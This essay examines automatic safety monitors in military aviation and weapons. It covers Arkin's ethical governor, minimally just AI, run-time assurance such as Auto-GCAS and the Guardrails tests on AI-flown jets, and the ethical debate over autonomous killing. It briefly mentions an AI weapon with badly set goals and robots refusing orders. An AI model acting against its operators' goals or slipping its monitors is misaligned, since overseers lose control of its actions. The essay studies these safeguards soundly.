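If software can only cancel attacks, every attack that goes ahead would also have gone ahead without it. If the software overlooks a hospital, for example, the strike happens as the human ordered. Even poor software therefore adds no unintended engagements, provided that people order the same attacks as before and that a cancelled weapon does no harm elsewhere.

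### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known early design comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. His final report to the U.S. Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes an artificial "conscience" that would keep armed robots within the laws of war and their rules of engagement. The central part of this conscience is the ethical governor, named after the device that kept steam engines at a safe speed.

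The governor sits between the software that proposes the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It checks each proposed use of lethal force in four steps:

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". Each identification comes with a degree of certainty, and the robot may not fire if this is below a threshold set before the mission.
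2. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions and blocks the attack if any of them applies. Those from the laws of war are stored permanently, and changing them takes special two-key permission. Those from the rules of engagement can change with each mission.
3. It checks whether the rules of engagement require an attack. If they don't, the robot holds fire.
4. It estimates the damage. The software searches for a combination of weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings, then compares that harm with the target's military importance.

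For the demonstration, Arkin's team rated the importance of targets from 1 to 5. The governor allowed no collateral damage at level 1 and even high collateral damage at level 5. The values were hypothetical, but any real version would need a similar table, and someone would have to decide how many civilian deaths each kind of target justifies.

A human can overrule the governor. The software reports which rule blocked the attack, and the team sketched an interface through which an operator would accept responsibility for an override.

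The team tested a prototype in a simulator, on an uncrewed aircraft whose controller attacked every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside the permitted attack zone. The governor blocked the attack because of the rule about cultural landmarks. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point from which a bomb would damage neither building. The people in the taxi might still have died, but the expected harm was within the limit for that target.

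The design assumes that the robot can identify targets accurately. The scenarios therefore tested whether the software applied its rules correctly, but not whether a real aircraft could tell soldiers from mourners.

Besides holding fire, the governor selects the weapon and the release point, so an error in its damage estimate could kill people who would have survived under the original plan. It restrains a robot that already has permission to fire, so it takes authority from another machine, not a human.

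Arkin's team also ran an online survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public, which closed in 2007. Among respondents, 56 percent found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, while 59 percent thought such a robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a well-educated Western man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, so the figures do not represent any country's opinion. They do suggest that people who object to robots killing can still welcome a robot that refuses to kill.

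### Minimally just AI

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, two Australian researchers, propose a less demanding standard in *The Humanitarian Imperative for Minimally-Just AI in Weapons* (2021). Their software would recognise a short list of things that are clearly wrong to attack, such as protected symbols, people and sites, and would not strike them. It would not judge whether an attack is right. They contrast this with "maximally just" AI, which must also determine what is permissible or required, and they consider Arkin's governor the most advanced attempt at it.

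In Scholz and Galliott's main example, a human has ordered an attack, but the weapon aborts it after detecting an unexpected red cross in the target area. They argue that if existing technology can do this, armed forces have a moral duty to use it, because it would prevent some accidental killings without giving a machine any authority to kill.

This is the closest weapon counterpart to Auto-GCAS. An operator who has not seen the red cross is much like a pilot who does not know the jet is descending. Both would almost certainly want the machine to step in but do not know enough to ask.

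Even simpler software could prevent some accidents. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the U.S. military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without the list and mistook the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. Software with an up-to-date list could have checked the target's coordinates against it and held fire without recognising anything in the picture.

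Recognising an emblem is harder, and the timing resembles the nuisance budget. As a weapon gets closer, its camera picks up more detail, but the weapon has less time to turn away. Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres per second and its camera has a 4-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide.

| Time to impact | Distance | Width of a one-metre red cross in the image |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3,000 metres | 3 pixels |
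| 5 seconds | 1,500 metres | 6 pixels |
| 3.3 seconds | 1,000 metres | 9 pixels |

If the missile needs 5 seconds to reach a safe place to crash, the software has to decide when the cross is only six pixels wide. A ten-metre cross on a hospital roof would be 60 pixels wide and far easier to recognise. The system would therefore protect large, well-marked hospitals much better than a medic with an armband.

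### Run-time assurance

Auto-GCAS uses a general method called run-time assurance, which pairs a complex controller with a simpler monitor. Engineers can check the monitor thoroughly, and it can override the controller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues survey the field in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) and use Auto-GCAS as their running example.

The main controller can be a pilot, an autopilot or a neural network. The monitor passes on the controller's commands as long as the system will stay safe, and otherwise changes them or switches to a backup manoeuvre. Because the monitor does not depend on how the controller works, engineers can replace the controller without verifying the monitor again.

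Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a state that breaks no rule yet from a state that is safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it will. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the strongest possible braking, the car is safe only while

v² ≤ 2ad

because v²/2a is the distance it needs to stop. A monitor that brakes fully at this limit keeps the car from hitting the wall, whatever the driver does. Auto-GCAS applies the same reasoning with a fly-up in place of the brakes.

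The monitor must also never let the system reach a state with no safe action left, a property Hobbs and colleagues call viability. An F-16 can nearly always avoid the ground by climbing, but a missile that turns away from a hospital still has to come down somewhere, and over a city there may be no empty ground within reach. A monitor that blocks the launch avoids this problem, but it must act earlier and with less information.

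### What engineers can and cannot prove

A proof about a ground-collision monitor depends on assumptions about its errors. Suppose that the map understates the height of the terrain by at most m, that the jet flies at most r below its predicted recovery path, and that the predicted clearance shrinks by at most s between one check and the next. The monitor takes over once the predicted clearance is no more than a buffer b. At that moment the predicted clearance is at least b − s, so the true clearance is at least

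b − s − m − r

The jet therefore misses the ground if the buffer is larger than the three errors combined. Engineers can measure each error by surveying terrain, flying recoveries and timing the computer. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real aircraft departs further from the model than engineers assumed. They also ask "who checks the checker?" A second monitor would need a third to check it, so many designers keep the first one simple enough to verify.

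A no-strike list allows a similar proof. Each site on the list has coordinates, and the weapon has a known blast radius and aiming error, so a monitor can block every shot that might reach a listed site. The proof assumes that the list is complete and that the weapon's data on its own position are accurate.

Nobody can write such a proof for a monitor that must recognise a civilian. Instruments can measure height, but civilian status is a legal category that can depend on what a person is doing and why. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) gives examples of how software could get this wrong. It describes a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy, although many migrant workers use them. Another might class any group of armed men as a target, even where people carry rifles to hunt or celebrate.

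Testers can only estimate how often such a monitor misses a civilian. To show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than one civilian in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 independent test cases without a miss. The result would apply only to people, places, weather and sensors similar to those in the tests.

Emblems fall between these cases. Their standard shape and colour make recognition easier to test, but smoke or a poor viewing angle can hide them, and most civilians do not display one.

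A monitor that vetoes half of all mistaken strikes is worth having even if nobody can prove in advance which ones it will stop. But its presence is a poor reason to approve a weapon that would be unacceptable without it.

### Tests on jets flown by AI

Much of the recent flight testing has used the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that software can fly. AI agents piloted it in 12 flight tests in December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

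Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a monitor called Guardrails on the same jet in September 2024. Auto-GCAS switches from the pilot's commands to its own, whereas Guardrails blends the two:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The value of λ is close to 0 when the jet is far from a limit and rises to 1 at the limit. The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. In 14 tests over five flights, the monitor enforced combinations of an altitude floor and ceiling, the edge of a closed airspace and a 4 g limit while the pilot tried to break them. The jet stayed within the altitude and airspace limits but exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g. It also bobbed near the altitude limits as the pilot kept pushing against them.

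Guardrails' mathematical guarantee applies only to a simplified aircraft, a point mass flying without wind. The small g violations occurred because the real jet's controls respond in a more complicated way than those in the model. Singletary and colleagues designed the monitor to supervise AI as well, but a human flew these tests.

Blending pilot and machine control lets a pilot keep half of the control over a turn, but it suits shooting less well because a weapon cannot be partly released. A monitor that blocks launches has to switch abruptly between allowing and preventing them, so each false alarm stops the whole attack.

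*X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an AI agent used live infrared data to steer the X-62 towards an airborne target and intercept it. A parallel programme tested safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, but Kohler gives no results from those tests.

The Air Force's VENOM programme is also modifying ordinary F-16s so that AI can fly them. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported in July that AI had flown one of the programme's six jets at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A human pilot handled the take-off and was ready to take over at any time, whereas in Auto-GCAS the machine backs up the pilot. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, plans to use the VENOM jets to test several AI agents, as a step towards pilots commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft. With nobody on board to take over, those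 aircraft will depend more on automatic monitors.

These flights are encouraging but limited evidence. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) points out that flight tests during development cover only a few encounters and are not meant to show that a system meets strict safety requirements. Guardrails also enforced only numerical limits, and a monitor can keep a jet above 18,700 feet without any information about what is on the ground.

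### Objections and replies

Enemies could exploit a software veto by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks. International law already forbids this, and a human attacker who sees the emblem is supposed to hold fire too. But the trick could work more reliably on software, because a person might notice soldiers loading shells into the marked truck. Letting an operator override the veto would help as long as the link to the weapon works. The harm is also limited, because a false emblem can protect a military target but cannot make the weapon attack anyone.

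Electronic emblems would make deception harder to spot and more rewarding. According to *A next generation protective emblem*, a protected vehicle or building can identify itself with lights, radio signals or radar beacons as well as a flag. A weapon could detect a beacon through smoke that hides a painted cross. But an enemy who copied the signal might be able to protect a column of tanks with it. If armed forces then began to ignore the signal, real hospitals would lose their protection. Coding the signals and checking them against a list of known sites would make such deception harder.

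Friendly troops could also die if a monitor refuses a strike they are waiting for. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 ordered strikes would hit protected people or sites by mistake. A monitor that stops 80 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest would prevent 8 mistakes and cancel about 20 legitimate strikes. Commanders might accept that if most of the 20 were attacks on supply depots that could wait a day, but they would probably switch the monitor off if half were meant to help soldiers under fire.

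The acceptable balance of errors varies with the task. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of elevator doors, which should reopen at the slightest doubt because a false alarm does almost no harm. The F-16 engineers had to keep false alarms very rare because the system was not to impede the pilot's mission. They also excluded some situations: Auto-GCAS must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling. A hold-fire monitor could similarly exclude missiles that defend a ship and attacks in support of troops in contact with the enemy. F-16 pilots can also select smaller safety buffers for low flying, and commanders could likewise raise the certainty required for a refusal, though a commander in a hurry could raise it so far that the monitor never refuses.

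Operators may take less care if they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes, as researchers feared novice F-16 pilots would. If a monitor stops 80 percent of mistaken strikes, operators would have to order five times as many mistaken strikes to cancel the benefit. One crew is unlikely to become that careless, but an armed force might make that many mistakes if it cut the number of people who review each target. To prevent this, commanders could require crews to justify every strike as if the weapon had no veto, and could investigate each refusal as a near miss.

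The last worry is that a safe-looking veto will help justify giving weapons more autonomy. Civilian engineers already use run-time assurance to justify using controllers that they cannot fully verify. Hobbs and colleagues call run-time assurance a near-term path to certification for autonomous controllers. The armed forces have used similar reasoning. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* describes a flight that tested a "multi-layer safety framework" on an uncrewed jet. Col. Tucker Hamilton, the service's head of AI testing, said that the flight "officially enables the ability to develop AI/ML agents" for air-to-air and air-to-surface combat.

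Supporters can reply that a veto works equally well on weapons that humans control. Scholz and Galliott's example begins with an attack that a human has ordered, and a government could require the veto on such weapons without approving any others. Hobbs and colleagues also say that a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. Still, this worry is harder to answer than the others because the replies depend on future policy, not engineering. Software that recognises a red cross to avoid it uses much the same methods as software that recognises a tank to attack it. A governor would also not satisfy people who have wider moral objections to autonomous weapons.

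### Weapons already in service

No weapon in service is publicly known to recognise a civilian or a protected emblem and cancel a human's attack by itself. Arkin's governor ran only in simulation, and minimally just AI remains a proposal.

Some weapons do hold fire automatically for simpler reasons. Naval guns have cut-outs that stop them from firing into their own ship, and some torpedoes shut down if they turn back towards the submarine that launched them. Britain's Brimstone missile can destroy itself if it finds no suitable target in the area set before launch. The guns and torpedoes respond to direction, much as Auto-GCAS responds to terrain. Brimstone has to recognise a vehicle to attack, but it does not look for civilians, so a bus full of them beside a tank would not stop it.

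For now, people decide whether to call off a strike. An operator who sees a civilian walk into the target area can steer a laser-guided missile away in its last seconds of flight, if there is still time and somewhere safe for it to land.

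## Arguments for and against carrying the F-16 rules over to weapons

The argument for letting a machine overrule a person also applies outside aviation. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, make it using the example of a driver who fails to brake. Sheridan also helped devise the ten-level scale of automation described earlier.

### Why acting beats warning

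In the example, the car ahead slows sharply and the driver does nothing. A computer first judges whether the traffic is unsafe and then whether the driver is responding, and it can get either judgement wrong. Let d be the probability that it notices the danger, n the probability that it notices the driver's inaction, and w the probability that the driver heeds a warning in time. The chances of preventing the accident are then

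warning: d × n × w
automatic braking: d × n

Since w, the share of warnings that drivers heed, cannot be more than 1, a warning cannot prevent more accidents than automatic braking. If d is 95 percent, n is 99 percent and w is 70 percent, the warning prevents 66 percent of the accidents and automatic braking prevents 94 percent.

False alarms are equally likely whether a system warns the driver or brakes automatically, but they do more harm when the machine acts. A needless warning annoys the driver, whereas needless emergency braking might cause a rear-end collision. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest letting the computer collect information until the last possible moment. A warning given that late would be useless because the driver would have no time to respond, but automatic brakes do not need the driver.

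They conclude that safety may require the machine to initiate a takeover, even in systems designed to keep humans in command. They also doubt that it is wise to blame people who had full authority but too little time to use it.

The F-16 engineers arrived at much the same reasoning through flight tests. This reasoning assumes, however, that a correct intervention harms nobody, which is true of automatic brakes and a fly-up but not of a weapon fired at a person.

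### How sure the machine should be

Inagaki and Sheridan discuss the harm of errors only in words. The cost rule, applied earlier to silent operators, turns it into a threshold. With p again the probability that intervention is needed, acting costs (1 − p) × L_false on average, where L_false is the loss from a needless takeover. Not acting costs p × L_miss, where L_miss is the loss from failing to act. The machine should therefore take over when

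p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses.

| Decision | L_false : L_miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Start a fly-up | 1 : 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Any action where both errors are equally bad | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Attack, if a wrongful killing is ten times as bad as a missed target | 10 : 1 | 91% |
| Cancel that attack | 1 : 10 | 9% |

With a threshold of 0.1 percent, Auto-GCAS seems to wait far too long. If one steep dive in 500 will end in a crash unless the software acts, the probability of a crash is 0.2 percent from the start of the dive, twice the threshold.

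But the formula compares acting now with never acting, and the software can also act later. Taking over early in all 500 dives causes 499 needless takeovers. If a needless takeover counts as a loss of 1 and a crash as a loss of 1,000, the total loss is 499. If the software waits until the last moment, nearly all the pilots will have started to pull out. If five have not, including the one who has fainted, the software causes four needless takeovers. If a late recovery fails 2 percent of the time, this adds an average loss of 20, for a total of 24. Waiting remains better unless late recoveries fail almost half the time.

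Needless takeovers can also lead pilots to switch the system off, so L_false is larger than a few lost seconds of flight.

Waiting works in the F-16 because alert pilots pull out on their own, which shows that they don't need help, and because a late fly-up works almost as well as an early one. A missile battery also gains information by waiting, but its target becomes harder to intercept. A machine that can only cancel attacks is more like the F-16 in this respect, since it can wait until just before the weapon can no longer turn away.

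The formula also leaves out who suffers each loss. In the F-16, both fall mainly on the pilot. In an attack, the attacker bears the loss from a missed target, but a mistaken strike kills somebody else.

### Auto-GCAS in the weapons debate

Few participants in the debate about autonomous weapons appear to use Auto-GCAS as an example. The clearest link is Col. Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's head of AI testing, who helped develop the system, according to Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone*. In a 2023 talk in London about the benefits and hazards of weapons with more autonomy, he noted that pilots had resisted Auto-GCAS because it took control of the aircraft, according to a conference summary quoted by Geek Native. He also warned about AI weapons with badly set goals. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo Australia, he clarified that his example was a thought experiment and that the Air Force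 had not simulated it.

Hamilton's remark is about whether pilots accept a machine that protects them. Whether a machine may use force against others is a separate question, and most arguments about it come from people writing about weapons in general.

### Takeover wherever people are too slow

The most permissive position is that a machine may take over whenever humans are too slow to protect themselves. If a sailor has the right to shoot down an incoming missile in self-defence but cannot react in time, a gun that fires by itself does what the sailor would have done. On this view, the gun serves that right just as a fly-up serves the pilot's wish to live.

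The philosopher Robert Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons, but he sets out the military case for them in *Killer Robots* (2007). He expected that in some kinds of combat, especially in the air, decisions critical to survival would often have to be made faster than a human can make them, so only robots could fight effectively. The radio links needed for human oversight would also be an obvious target for the enemy.

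Supporters of the position mostly defend narrower versions. Hawley accepts near-autonomous fire against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and the Pentagon exempts some defences against sudden or massed attacks from senior review. The Mitchell Institute (2024), an American air power think tank, goes further and argues that well-designed autonomous weapons can make the use of force more ethical. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before autonomous lethal engagement, but even this proposal would exempt time-critical defence.

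Supporters can add that a human still makes the important decision, only earlier. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* points to the three settings that air defence commanders already use:

- **Weapons hold:** crews fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- **Weapons tight:** crews fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile.
- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

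A commander who picks a setting does not approve every shot. Deveraux (2026) similarly wants humans to set the limits of each mission, and wants to make autonomous weapons responsible through certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

One weakness in the comparison with the F-16 is that speed does not help a machine identify its target. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had time but lacked information.

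Automation is also partly responsible for the shortage of time in combat, because an enemy can respond to a faster weapon with one of its own. Auto-GCAS has no such effect, since the ground does not approach faster when jets have it. Sparrow expected that once one country had weapons that could fight without oversight, every other country would have a powerful incentive to get them.

Finally, self-defence matters less when nobody is aboard. Suppose a soldier faces a stranger who may be about to shoot, and counts being killed as no better or worse than killing a civilian. By the cost rule, the soldier should fire if the stranger is more than 50 percent likely to be hostile. For a robot worth a hundredth of a human life, the threshold is 99 percent. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 that a robot can "shoot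 second", moving closer and returning fire only after the other side has fired. Sparrow predicted that fighters would become uncrewed because humans are too slow. But an uncrewed fighter that fires to save itself saves only equipment, unless it is also protecting people elsewhere.

The permissive position is most convincing for defences against missiles and shells that threaten people. A correct shot at a missile kills nobody, so the main danger is misidentification.

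### Takeover only to stop an attack

A narrower position is that machines may take control of weapons only to prevent a use of force. Scholz and Galliott propose something close to this, software that would abort a strike when it detects a red cross but would have no authority to kill.

Critics of autonomous weapons have principles that would allow a machine to cancel a strike, because cancelling a strike does not initiate lethal force. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues for a duty not to delegate the authority to initiate lethal force to a machine. Heyns also requires a human decision to initiate it.

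Under the cost rule, a machine needs little evidence to cancel an attack. In the table above, the threshold is 9 percent for cancelling an attack and 91 percent for starting one.

These two thresholds are the same test, since a target that is 91 percent likely to be legitimate is 9 percent likely not to be. Given the same targets and estimates, a machine that starts attacks and one that cancels them would strike the same people. The thresholds are therefore no reason to consider the cancelling machine more acceptable. Its advantage is that a human has also examined the target and can answer for the decision to attack it.

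Operators may still dislike such a machine more than pilots dislike Auto-GCAS. In a second example, Inagaki and Sheridan consider a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car behind. The computer can briefly ignore the driver's steering, which they call hard protection, or stiffen the wheel while still letting the driver force it round, which they call soft protection.

In a simulator study by Inagaki and his colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking. They did not fully accept hard protection, which blocks a driver's action, even though it prevented accidents better than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

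A fly-up usually belongs to the first kind and a cancelled strike to the second, so the system's popularity with F-16 pilots is weak evidence that weapon crews would welcome a veto. Crews could resist even more strongly than the drivers did, because the simulated computer never made a mistake and a real one would.

Soft protection may be the better model for weapons. A launch control could require a second, deliberate confirmation whenever the software detects a protected site. But the extra step prevents a mistake only if the operator reconsiders, and a crew under fire may confirm out of habit.

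Sparrow doubts that software can make the ethical judgements involved. In a later paper, *Robots and respect* (2016), he criticises Arkin's ethical governor for treating ethics as a set of clear rules in a clear order. He also rejects the idea of a robot that asks a human for help with hard cases, because a machine that can't make ethical judgements reliably can't tell which cases are hard either. A veto limited to red crosses and listed sites largely avoids these objections because it needs only a short list of prohibitions.

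### What the pilot accepts and the target does not

The strictest position is that killing is a different kind of decision from flying an aircraft, however fast or accurate the machine is. The simplest reason is that the target of a weapon has not consented to its use and cannot turn it off, whereas a pilot who leaves Auto-GCAS on accepts its protection and can override it or switch it off.

Some defenders of drones argue that there is a form of consent to weapons too. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's argument that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes against militants to the Pakistani army's far more destructive operations. The same argument could support autonomous weapons that kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

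Sparrow replies that such consent is coerced. The civilians would be choosing between two dangers that others had imposed on them, perhaps in a war they opposed. It may be rational to prefer the smaller danger, but this does not entitle anyone to impose it. A pilot who declines Auto-GCAS, by contrast, faces only the ordinary risks of flying. Sparrow thinks the argument really rests on the lower number of deaths, not on consent.

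Lack of consent alone cannot settle whether machines should control weapons, because the target of a soldier's rifle has not consented either. The pilot's consent justifies the F-16 system, but every weapon needs a different justification. Anyone who objects specifically to autonomous weapons has to explain why it is worse for a machine to decide than for a soldier.

The argument from consent also supports machines that can only cancel attacks. The people spared would almost certainly have agreed to the cancellation, and the commander who gives up some attacks can agree in advance. The exception is friendly troops who need a strike that the machine cancels.

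### Who answers for a death

Sparrow's explanation in 2007 was responsibility. He imagined an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. If a human had done this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- **The programmers.** They may have warned buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, they could also neither predict nor control what it did.
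- **The commander.** An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But the more freely a machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices.
- **The machine.** Punishment has to make the guilty party suffer, and it is hard to imagine a machine suffering in a way that would matter to us.

Sparrow compares armed robots to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to bear responsibility for killing. Armed robots could remain in the same position for a long time.

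He believes that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death. Soldiers owe their enemies at least enough respect that someone answers for killing them, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He therefore considers it wrong to use a weapon if nobody can fairly answer for its killings.

Sparrow's argument hardly applies to Auto-GCAS, which performs one predictable manoeuvre and does not choose anyone to kill. He also accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were much like other long-range weapons that can go astray. But a milder form of the problem had already appeared in the dispute over the reprimand issued after a Patriot missile shot down an F/A-18.

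Putting a human in charge of every shot does not always solve the problem. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) analyses an operator who sees a computer's classification and then engages or aborts. If the operator engages everything the computer calls a target, the result is the same as if the computer had fired alone. Sparrow raises a similar difficulty about fighter pilots who rely on software to tell friends from enemies.

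Schieman rejects Sparrow's conclusion in *The Soldier's Share*, arguing that people already understand war well enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. Heyns takes the danger of a "responsibility vacuum" seriously but lists practical remedies, such as assigning responsibility in advance and reviewing recordings of every lethal use. He warns that military law generally holds commanders liable only if they knew or should have known that a subordinate would commit a crime. A commander who does not understand the software may therefore not be liable.

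Assigning responsibility in advance gives relatives of those killed someone to hold to account, but blaming that person is still unfair if they could not foresee what the weapon would do. Sparrow's argument is therefore much stronger against weapons that learn or behave unpredictably than against simple ones.

### Whether a machine may decide to kill

The argument from dignity would apply even to a perfectly predictable weapon. Heyns asks whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, even if the machine obeys the law and saves lives on average. If so, he writes, no level of technical performance can justify the weapon. He believes a human should make the decision and bear the moral weight of each life lost.

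Heyns distinguishes autonomous weapons from surgical and rescue robots, which affect life and death but never decide to kill. Auto-GCAS belongs with the rescue robots, so the number of pilots it saves does not bear on his objection to letting machines decide to kill.

Asaro argues that the laws of war implicitly require a human decision to use lethal force, so any death that results from a machine's decision is arbitrary. Heyns also reports this argument. Kahn (2022) calls Asaro's view "Prohibitionism" and finds much in its favour but explores an alternative. Human Rights Watch objects that machines would kill without being able to understand or respect the value of a human life.

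In 2016 Sparrow offered a philosophical basis for this intuition, drawing on Thomas Nagel's argument that people must treat each other as persons even in war. A soldier who asks whether someone is a combatant or a civilian acknowledges that this person might have a right not to be attacked. Sparrow argues that when a machine selects the target, nobody has that relationship with the person who dies.

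Sparrow concedes that this argument works best if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a tool, the killer is the person who sent it, and that person did make a decision. He then argues instead that using such a weapon can express disrespect. Conventions partly determine whether people see a way of killing as disrespectful, but he thinks they can still matter enough to justify a ban.

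*Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply in the same journal, argues that there is no such moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. Artillery crews, for example, often do not see the people they kill. Sharkey (2018) also opposes relying on dignity alone, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons violate it too.

These replies weaken the claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely disrespectful. They do not make a fly-up a precedent for killing, because someone who thinks artillery and autonomous weapons are morally alike still has to justify both. The dignity argument also does not apply when a machine shoots down an uncrewed missile, since nobody's dignity suffers.

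### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) combines parts of all these arguments but does not oppose every autonomous weapon. It aims to prevent the use of the most unacceptable ones, according to its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the ICRC wants to ban weapons whose effects the operator cannot adequately predict and weapons that directly target people.

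The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes a mainly legal case. An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, or where or when. Commanders must therefore make sure in advance that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, for as long as it is active and throughout the area it covers.

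The F-16 engineers had a similar task, in that they had to make one manoeuvre acceptable in every situation that could trigger it. They had a map of the terrain, which does not change during a flight, whereas a commander has to allow for people who may surrender, be wounded or walk into the area after the weapon starts searching. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds that delegating such decisions reduces the user's moral agency and the dignity of the people attacked.

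For weapons outside the two banned categories, the Red Cross wants limits on targets, area, duration and scale, along with effective human supervision. Militaries already follow some of these limits. They typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where no civilians are present, and a human who can intervene supervises almost all of these weapons. The Red Cross warns that these limits are loosening.

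The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions to a draft treaty text. One would ban weapons triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The other would allow autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and missiles. They could not attack a civilian bus that soldiers have borrowed, which can be a lawful target while the soldiers use it but may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

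These rules would allow much of the missile defence that supporters of fast automatic weapons care about most, but would ban machines from selecting people as targets. In August 2026, the Red Cross president and the UN secretary-general called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line", according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*.

Governments have not agreed to negotiate such a treaty. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status.
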